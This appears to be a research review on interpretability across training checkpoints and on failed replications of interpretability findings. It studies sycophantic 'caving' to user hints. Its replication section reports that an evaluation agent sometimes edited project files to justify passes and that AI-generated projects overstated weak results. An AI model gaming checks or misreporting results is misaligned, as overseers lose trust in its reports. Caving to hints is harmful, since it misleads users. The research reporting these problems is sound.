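The finished models were quite weak on this test, however. They predicted B only about 4 to 5% of the time, so a loss of 3 points is most of their accuracy, and the result for a single set of random heads could vary by several points. Xu therefore compared each result with four to eight random sets. The finished models also did worse on these artificial sequences than their early checkpoints, which must have scored at least 10% because removing heads lowered their accuracy by that much.

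Barez and colleagues describe research in which induction heads also change function during training, becoming function vector heads, which help a model work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. They conclude that a model can keep an ability while the mechanism behind it changes, and that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to another.

### Features that last

Heads are fixed parts of the network, but autoencoder features have to be matched between checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted two features as the same if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. The later checkpoint's autoencoder may have missed some features that seem to disappear, since autoencoders trained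 with different seeds learn somewhat different features even from a frozen model.

The researchers singled out persistent features, meaning those that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. The smaller model had 51, out of 2,408 features active at the end, and the larger model had 49. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's persistent features and 59% of the larger model's were present. At that point the smaller model still predicted text badly.

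The persistent features appear early partly because of how they are defined. With six checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, a feature had to appear by step 40,000 to count as persistent. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active before training, which suggests that training partly amplified structure in the random weights.

The finished model's predictions depend on the persistent features. Removing all 51 from Pythia-160M raised its prediction loss by 0.90 nats, which means the probability of the right token fell to about 40% of its previous value on average. Removing 49 similarly broad features with shorter histories raised the loss by 0.57 nats, but the 95% intervals for the two results overlapped. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where removing the persistent features raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14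 for the features with shorter histories.

An analyst would find most of these features uninformative, though. In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the loss came from 19 persistent features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to fragments of characters and encoding errors. Removing the 32 with clearer meanings had almost no effect.

An early checkpoint was also a better guide to when a feature would be active than to what it would do. At step 1,000, the persistent features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions in activation space were nearly unrelated to their final directions. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the finished model's autoencoders raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features. A steering vector taken from that checkpoint would probably fail in the finished model, even if the feature's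 description still fit.

An analyst at step 1,000 would have had difficulty picking out the persistent features without knowing the outcome. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from the features' early activity, and it reached an AUC of 0.80 in the smaller model. But only 1.2% of the candidates were persistent, and only 4 of the 37 features that the classifier ranked highest were. This is about nine times the rate expected from picking at random.

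Xu's early heads have the same problem. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for early signs of later behaviour is retrospective, because researchers first identify the finished mechanism and then look for it in saved checkpoints. Choosing the right parts in advance is much harder.

### One autoencoder for several checkpoints

Crosscoders avoid matching features afterwards by training one autoencoder on several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied them to three families of models with about a billion parameters. For three checkpoints with activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ on the same text, a crosscoder computes one shared list of feature strengths:

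f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the same f, but with separate directions:

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁, and similarly for x₂ and x₃

Because all the checkpoints contribute to f, a feature's activity alone does not show which of them contains it. The researchers therefore estimated how much each feature affected the model's choice between a right and a wrong verb form at each checkpoint, and calculated

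share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints

A feature with shares of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33 matters equally at all three checkpoints. The shares use absolute values, so a feature whose effect reverses sign can also look persistent.

Pythia 1B's accuracy on these grammar questions rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Many of its important features were the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of the two. A feature for plural nouns describing people had 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while one for prepositions had 99% at 286 billion. Two equally accurate checkpoints can therefore rely on partly different features.

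Features also tended to become more abstract. Early ones often responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages gradually gave way to features shared between languages. This shift continued between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, although the model performed similarly at both points.

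The crosscoders reconstructed even the early checkpoints fairly well, but Bayazit and colleagues, who described the features by hand, found those from early checkpoints harder to interpret. Some of the apparent growth in abstract features could therefore come from later features being easier for people to name.

### Why a checkpoint is not a finished smaller model

To study how models trained on less data work, a researcher might take a checkpoint from a longer run instead of training a new model. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut by comparing models trained from start to finish on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. They gave all the models the same short fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, then tested them on easy mathematics problems.

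| Model | General language tasks | Easiest problems, one attempt | Easiest problems, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints did worse on every measure. The difference was tiny on general language tasks, which the researchers tested before fine-tuning. With one attempt at each mathematics problem, the two 20-billion-token models differed by about one question in 430. With 16 attempts, the gap was much larger, and at 40 billion tokens the complete run solved nearly twice as many problems as the checkpoint.

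Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. While it is high, the weights learn quickly but keep overshooting, because each step depends on a small and therefore noisy batch of text. In a simple bowl-shaped problem, this jitter raises the average loss by about

ησ²/4

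where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the extra loss, and lowering it almost to zero lets the weights settle near the bottom.

When the learning rate falls depends on the planned length of the run. Many schedules follow half a cosine wave, so a quarter of the way through, the learning rate is still about 85% of its maximum. A checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run would be at this stage, whereas a run planned for 40 billion tokens would have finished lowering its learning rate by then.

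Qi and colleagues compared only performance, so their experiment can't show whether the two kinds of model use different mechanisms. But it gives a reason for caution about the Pythia results. Every Pythia checkpoint except the last comes from an unfinished learning-rate schedule, and some of the turnover among heads and features may depend on how much the weights are still changing. A researcher could test this by training briefly from an early checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, and checking whether the circuit changes.

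This problem arises only when researchers use a checkpoint in place of a finished model. A checkpoint is still just as suitable for studying the training run it came from.

### What survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most models that people use are trained further after pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Developers fine-tune them on example conversations and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A circuit found in the pretrained model helps explain the released model only if it is still there after these stages.

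Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced one mechanism through checkpoints. They studied caving, their term for a model abandoning a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with their values from a run without the hint. This reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

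Pretrained models often caved, abandoning correct answers, when they were given the questions as plain text. They rarely caved in chat format, but most of them could barely answer the questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. This weakness made the mechanism look absent before fine-tuning. In chat format, fine-tuned models seemed to cave more than their pretrained versions in four out of six cases, but in plain text this increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

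Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. The model then caved to hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Eight attention heads that the researchers had identified in Meta's fine-tuned version accounted for 54 to 73% of the changed answers.

They also copied these heads' query and output weights from the pretrained models into the fine-tuned ones, and the rate of caving barely changed. This suggests that fine-tuning had not built the behaviour into those weights, but the heads may still have worked differently than before, because their input came from other layers that had been fine-tuned.

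Reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change in two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between each model's versions from before and after this stage. The swaps accounted for between 61 and 73% of the difference in the hints' effect. For example, if a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.30 before reinforcement learning and by 0.40 after it, a swap that moved the earlier version from 0.30 to 0.37 would account for 70% of the difference.

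Some random sets of layers in one of the models did just as well, but these included the layer with that model's most important head for caving. When the researchers excluded the layers containing the known heads, every new random set accounted for less than 30%. The pretrained mechanism seems to have survived in these models, while later training changed when and how strongly they used it. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

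How well a circuit survives may depend on the type of further training. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, once by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and once by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the original circuits and caused more forgetting of earlier abilities. But it taught the new task faster, so reinforcement learning may have preserved more partly because it had changed the model less. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model had changed.

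## Does the history of training explain the finished model?

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's mechanisms formed and which early parts later disappeared. Researchers disagree about whether this history helps explain the finished model.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that the history of training does help explain the finished model. She compares studying only the final checkpoint to explaining an animal's traits without evolution. Unless we consider how a system developed, she writes, "it is difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it lost its function during training, or it may be a side effect that never had a function.

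Neel Nanda, who has worked on circuits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described the opposite approach on the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that, to a first approximation, mechanistic interpretability is "entirely about looking at the final network". When he studied small networks that learn modular addition, he first worked out the finished network's algorithm, then used it to explain the training. *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that it helps to start from a network researchers understand, because networks are so confusing that researchers easily mislead themselves.

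A model's weights and input determine its output, so two models with identical weights behave identically, however they were trained. Taken strictly, this argument means that training history can at most suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test on the final weights.

Saphra and Nanda both take moderate positions. Nanda expected some networks to contain "weird vestigial organs" and thought that explaining them might require looking at training, though he knew of no concrete case. Saphra accepts that "not all claims require any observation of the training process", and gives the example of a claim that a neuron responds to a certain property. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions. She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several intermediate checkpoints.

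### How a model works and why it works that way

Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says most researchers want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way.

An answer to the second question can be quite concrete. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) records every change to a network's weights during training. If W₀ is a layer's initial weight matrix and ΔWₜ is the change at step t, the finished layer turns an input x into

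W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x + … + ΔW_Tx

Each change to the model during training comes from particular examples, so adding up the changes shows which examples contributed most to the result. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) does something similar for single features, splitting the training signal into three components and adding up how much each contributed to a feature over the whole run.

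Such a sum describes what happened in one run. It doesn't show what would have happened without a given example, because removing the example would also have changed every later step. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that research tracing behaviour back to training data often confuses the two. The paper, which Saphra co-wrote, argues that a science of AI has to study training, partly because an account of a training process applies to any model the process produces. "How" questions are therefore mostly about one trained model, while "why" questions are mostly about models trained the same way.

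Saphra's main example of a misleading snapshot depends on this distinction. Image classifiers performed better when researchers prevented them from forming neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. These neurons can look essential in a finished classifier, but later work traced them to an early stage of training. This is good evidence that the task doesn't require selective neurons, but weaker evidence that a finished network doesn't use the ones it has, because a network trained without them could develop something else instead. Testing whether a finished network uses them requires switching them off in that network.

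Conversely, experiments on a finished model can't show what caused an ability to develop. If removing the induction heads harms the model's in-context learning, its ability to learn from the text in its prompt, then the model relies on those heads now, but the ability may have first developed for another reason. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the formation of the heads caused the ability. They changed the architecture so that a single layer could do what normally takes two heads in successive layers. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

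### A stage when Pythia prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models that get worse at the indirect object task during training before they get better. In this task, a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They counted an answer as right if "Mary" scored higher than "John", so guessing gives 50%.

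The 160-million-parameter model started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. At the low point, it gave the repeated name about twice the probability of the correct one, 2.4% against 1.2%. Its general ability to predict text kept improving, and its loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The models with 410 million and one billion parameters had similar dips.

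The dip appeared in all nine of the PolyPythia runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, and the lowest accuracy in each run averaged 27.7%. Because they took the lowest checkpoint from each run, even a model that guessed would score slightly below 50%. But with 100 prompts, the sampling error is only about 5 percentage points, so guessing is very unlikely to produce such low scores. Accuracy was also low with new names and sentence templates, at 34.2%.

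To find where the wrong preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin changed the model's activations at the second mention of the repeated name, "John" in the example. In three layers, they replaced these activations with ones from a prompt where a third person, such as Alice, gives the drink. They also tried random vectors of the same length. The table shows the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one.

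| Activations at the second mention | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| From a prompt with a third name | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random | +0.17 | −0.34 |

Disrupting the second mention raised the logit difference by about 0.95 at the low point and lowered it by about 4.1 at the end of training, leaving it close to zero both times. This is expected, because without the second mention the prompt doesn't indicate which of the two people is giving the drink. The intervention mostly removes the model's preference, whichever name it favours, so the reversal in the intervention's effect partly restates the reversal in that preference.

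The experiment does help locate the change, however. Random vectors at the first "John" raised the logit difference by about 2.1 at both stages, and random vectors at "Mary" lowered it at both stages. Among the four positions tested, the effect reversed between stages only at the second "John".

### Copying comes before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the attention heads responsible. They used one set of prompts to select heads whose replacement helped the model at its low point, and found 21 among the 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model. On new prompts, they replaced each selected head's output at the final token with its average output on prompts where no name was repeated. The logit difference rose by 0.80, about enough to cancel the model's original preference for the wrong name. It also rose by 0.18 to 0.38 in the two larger models and in a separately trained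 model of the smallest size.

This shows that the heads do harm, but not how. The researchers therefore changed only the information the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy whatever name they receive from that position.

At the end of training, a different head does the most to counteract the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, 93% of this head's attention at the final token goes to the second mention, and the head strongly lowers that name's score. At the low point, less than 1% of its attention went to that mention, and it had almost no direct effect on the score. A thousand steps later, that share had risen to 85% and the model was recovering.

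To test whether this head could fix the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the low-point checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, compared with +3.790 at the end of training. The head therefore recovered

(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35%

of the total improvement. The corresponding heads recovered 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose to between 69% and 89%.

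For the transplant to work, the early model must already have produced much of the information the mature head needs, in a form the head could read. This is somewhat surprising, because Stecher and colleagues found that the directions of lasting features in Pythia changed almost completely after step 1,000. Some signals between parts of the network may settle earlier than those features.

The evidence from other models is less detailed. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, repetition again did harm before the suppressing heads had any effect. In OLMo, disrupting the second mention helped early and hurt later, but the early gain was only 0.04, compared with an initial logit difference of −0.22. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that all these models share one circuit.

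### What a score near or below chance can mean

A model that fails a task can still have real, reproducible structure. Pythia's wrong answers at step 2,000 came from a mechanism that copies names. The dip in accuracy appeared in every run, and models trained with different seeds failed in the same way. A researcher who excluded the checkpoint for poor accuracy or dismissed it as noisy would miss this structure.

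Accuracy of 50% is ambiguous too. Before training, the model scores about 50% because it has learned nothing about the names. It passes through 50% again as it recovers, when copying and suppression are probably both active and roughly cancel out. Removing components one at a time can distinguish these cases, because if the two mechanisms are cancelling out, removing the copying heads should raise accuracy and removing the suppressing head should lower it.

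An analyst also can't assume that a location in the network has the same role throughout training. The information at the second mention leads to wrong answers at one stage and right ones at the other. A report that the second mention "matters" would be correct at both stages but would hide this difference. Ranking components by the absolute size of their effects, as many circuit searches do, hides it too.

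Such a reversal can happen even when accuracy isn't below chance. Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test on the later-year task, with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17". In the 410-million-parameter model, replacing the activations at the "23" with those for another year improved the score at step 1,000, when the model was already right 55% of the time. The same replacement lowered the score at the end of training.

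### Could the finished Pythia have revealed the dip?

Pythia's dip supports parts of both positions. Dahiya and Blondin found the suppressing head by starting with the finished model, as Nanda recommends, and tracing the head back through earlier checkpoints. Removing it from the finished 160-million-parameter model lowers the logit difference by 2.66, a result that doesn't depend on having those checkpoints.

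By contrast, Dahiya and Blondin identified the copying heads at the low point, by the harm they did there. They could easily have missed these heads by working backwards from the ones that matter most at the end. The finished model also shows no obvious sign that it once preferred the wrong name.

The history also suggests why the model has a head that lowers the repeated name's score. The copying heads had already raised that score, so a head that lowered it could improve the model's predictions. But the order of events alone doesn't prove this. Dahiya and Blondin say they don't know why copying develops first, and that the training data might impose the order. Finding out would require changing the data or interfering with the copying heads during training, and checking whether suppression still develops.

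### Abilities that appear and then fade

Pythia lost a faulty early preference as training continued, but small transformers can also lose useful abilities. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on an artificial task that they could solve either by using examples in the prompt or by remembering answers from training. The models first learned to use the examples and later switched to memory, while their training loss kept falling.

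*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied how this happens in a transformer with two layers of attention heads. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One example always belonged to the same class as the third character, and each class kept its label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label from the matching example or remember which label went with the class.

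The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell these strategies apart. A model that copies from the matching example will then always give the swapped label, and one that relies on memory never will. Early in training, the model mostly copied from the example. Later it used a hybrid strategy, in which it used memory to identify the right label and then copied that label from the prompt.

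The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, the checkpoints behaved much as before, except those from the very start. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own token instead. A researcher who saw the familiar second-layer heads in the finished model might wrongly conclude that it still learned from its examples.

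The finished model's hybrid strategy depends heavily on both layers. When the researchers cut one of the ways the first layer feeds the second, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a one-layer model can learn the same strategy, so the task doesn't require this dependence. Analyzing the final weights shows that the model needs its first layer, but only the model's training can explain why.

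The dependence could be left over from the earlier strategy, but the shared structure may instead form as a model learns the hybrid strategy, even if the model never used the earlier one. When the researchers trained a model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, its second layer also became temporarily suitable for learning from examples.

### Using history to change the outcome

Singh and colleagues summarised their explanation in a small mathematical model. Gradient descent learns four vectors by minimising

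L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Vectors a, b and c represent learning from examples, while d, b and c represent the hybrid strategy. Both strategies need b and c, so learning one strategy helps with learning the other. The last term makes a and d compete. Vector d has more entries than a and takes longer to learn, so learning from examples appears first.

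If μ is above zero, the first bracket cannot reach zero. The model can then eliminate its loss only by learning d, and the competition pushes a back to zero. If μ is zero, either strategy can eliminate the loss, so the model keeps the one it learns faster.

This suggested that in-context learning would last if the data made it as accurate as the hybrid strategy. The researchers therefore made the matching example the exact drawing the model had to label, instead of a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This result is stronger evidence for a historical explanation than watching the ability fade, because the explanation led to a successful change in training.

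The variety of the training data also matters. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on only a few tasks memorised them immediately, while those trained on many often kept a general solution. At moderate variety, the general solution appeared and then faded. Researchers have not agreed on one cause. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses the idea that in-context learning emerges because it is at first more accurate for rare classes, and that memorisation later becomes as accurate.

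All of these experiments used artificial tasks. In the larger models that Singh and colleagues tested, fading took much longer and was incomplete when training ended, so it is unclear how often large language models lose abilities in this way.

### Can a leftover still affect behaviour?

The final weights contain any leftover circuit, but an analyst may not test the inputs that activate it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a possible example. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could succeed by checking either property. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that followed the same pattern.

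The researchers then tested strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. Most models consistently followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a few accepted any of these strings that began with an opening bracket. That shortcut would give only 75% accuracy on ordinary strings, since it accepts all the valid ones and half of the invalid ones. These models must therefore have been doing something else on ordinary strings.

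Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a circuit that the models needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. Two observations support this. Similar models that ended up counting brackets often went through a stage that looked like the shortcut. The shortcut also survived only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits. The researchers did not isolate the circuit, so it is only a plausible case of the vestigial organ that Nanda expected.

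Testing unusual strings would have exposed the shortcut without any knowledge of training. But there are countless unusual strings, and early checkpoints suggest which ones to try. Removing components and testing only ordinary strings would be a poor substitute, because removing a head had only weakly related effects on ordinary and unusual strings.

### Does history help to predict further training?

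Saphra also thinks that knowing why a model works as it does helps to predict its future behaviour. The argument for looking only at the present applies again to further training. The next update depends on the current weights, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates them), the training settings and the next batch of data. Anyone who knew all of these exactly would learn nothing more about that update from the model's earlier training.

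In practice, researchers summarise the current state with a few measurements, which may leave out something important. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, briefly tripled the weight decay of small networks that were learning modular addition. Checkpoints differed reliably in how they responded to this change. But once loss and weight size were taken into account, 15 measurements of the checkpoints' weights, activations and gradients didn't help to find checkpoints from other runs that would respond alike. Adding these measurements appeared to improve the matching by 16%, but 30% of the placebo tests did at least as well.

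That shows the limits of those measurements, but it doesn't show that a record of the past would fill the gap. *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) tested this by measuring how quickly small networks learned a new task over 100 further updates. Adding a short summary of each network's history to 748 measurements of its current state made predictions of that speed 21% worse. However, the test used only six histories, and reliably detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 200 or more.

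In a second experiment, Hofmann and Mäder tried to forecast the final error of 1,560 training runs. After 12 of up to 240 epochs (passes through the training data), a model that used the history made 30% smaller errors than a forecast that assumed the current error would stay the same. By epoch 48, the two did about equally well. They concluded, after seeing the results, that history helps mainly while the current state poorly predicts the outcome. If this holds for larger models, history would be most useful for forecasting from early and therefore weak checkpoints.

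### What each side can claim

A model's training history can't overturn a well-tested finding about what the finished model computes. If removing an attention head changes the model's answers, the head matters, whatever it did earlier in training. A vestigial structure, left over from earlier in training, is also part of the final weights, so researchers can test whether it still does anything. But they need to choose suitable inputs, because a structure that does nothing on familiar inputs may still do harm on others.

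Researchers who study training can explain why a model has structure that its task doesn't require, and can sometimes change which abilities it keeps. They can also find mechanisms that leave little trace in the finished model, such as Pythia's early preference for the wrong name. Their explanations need testing like any other causal claim. A mechanism that appears just before an ability may have caused it, but the convincing evidence comes from cases where researchers changed the training and the outcome changed as predicted.

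## Which interpretability findings failed to replicate, and was weak signal the cause?

In the best-documented cases where a later study contradicted an interpretability finding, the original conclusion failed even though other researchers got much the same measurements, which suggests that noise was not the cause.

Rerunning the same code on the same data checks whether a published finding's numbers are right. Repeating the study on new data or another model checks how far the finding extends. Researchers can also test a finding by using it for a purpose it should serve. For example, a method that locates a fact inside a model should help researchers edit that fact.

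If an experiment is rerun on the same model and fails, the original claim loses its support. Failure on a different model may only narrow the claim, and it is hard to judge by how much because, as Trott points out, nobody has a clear account of what a representative sample of language models would be. A finding that fails in a practical application may still be true if the application depended on something the finding never established.

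### Running the code again

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agent tries to reproduce a project's results, compares them with the written report and marks the project against a checklist. The researchers applied it to 30 projects.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of published findings are wrong. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and human researchers produced the other ten. A project counted as failing if it failed a single item in any of three runs, and the checklist included minor faults such as redundant code. On average, the human projects passed 79% of the checks and the AI-generated projects about 75%.

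The faults in the human repositories were mostly practical. One repository, for a paper on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the paper's evaluations. Another contained a notebook that would not open.

Some of the AI-generated projects did present a weak signal as a strong one. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the indirect object task, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, which means its output slightly favored the wrong name on average. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third project reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention.

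All 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human repositories failed the check for error bars or significance tests on their main results. Without either, a reader can't tell whether a small effect is more than noise.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 they missed. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%. However, only one expert judged each project, and the experts had co-written the paper. In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

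Running the code mainly tests whether the reported results are right. The checklist also includes a test of whether a finding carries over to a new model, but one successful example is enough to pass. Most of the well-known failures in interpretability appeared in more demanding tests with new data or new uses.

### BERT neurons that changed their meaning

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the interpretation can depend on where the inputs come from.

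Among questions from Quora, one neuron in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron responded most to historical events, often in sentences that began with a date. On novels, it responded to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but misleading interpretation.

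The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether the sentences had been selected at random or because they strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly selected sentences, so the patterns were real features of the sentences. But they weren't specific to neurons, since random directions gave patterns in 27 of 33 sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

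The main cause was that each dataset covers a narrow part of language. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the datasets occupy different regions of the activation space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to sit near each other at the edge of their dataset's region and have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators' readiness to see patterns, which varied a lot from person to person.

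A few unusual sentences accounted for only part of the effect. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top activations for that dataset, but when the researchers removed them, the patterns still changed between datasets.

Some of BERT's neurons did have a consistent relation to particular words. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In any single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of the pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but if the datasets were independent, chance would produce this only about once in 100 million pairs.

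Later work tried to avoid the problem by choosing neurons and text more carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next token, which should behave more consistently across topics. It drew each neuron's prompts from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that an interpretation could still be misleading if the neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

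### Steering vectors that work on some inputs

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that a steering vector's effect can vary a lot between inputs. So even if a vector changes a model's behaviour as intended on average, its direction may not represent that behaviour in general.

They also tested the vectors under four changes to the prompts. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly worked on the new ones too. The amount that a vector's effect varied between inputs carried over less well, with a correlation of 0.54 in Llama-2-7B and 0.34 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Part of this correlation may come from the size of the effect, because if a vector barely changes the model's behaviour, its effect has little room to vary.

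Weak signal partly explains the failures, because some concepts were hard to steer at all. But the failures were also systematic, because how well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset rather than the model. An average over many concepts would hide the difference between those that a vector controls fairly well and those it hardly affects.

### Editing a fact away from where it seems to be

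Meng and colleagues' causal tracing pointed to the middle-layer MLPs, so they designed ROME. It edits one MLP layer to make the model give a new answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME worked well, which seemed to support the tracing result.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit for each individual fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they compared a layer's tracing effect with the success of an edit at that layer:

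success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to only 94.8%.

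ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers therefore also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained about 59% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task where the edit had to restore the right answer on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

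The model answered all of these questions correctly, so an inability to do the task can't explain the result. Some of the answers may have come from surface cues rather than recall, as Saynova and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL, but the edits still worked well. The findings also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of facts.

Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers can use tracing and editing to answer different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Many layers seem to allow such a change, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. The original tracing results can still be right about where the information passes.

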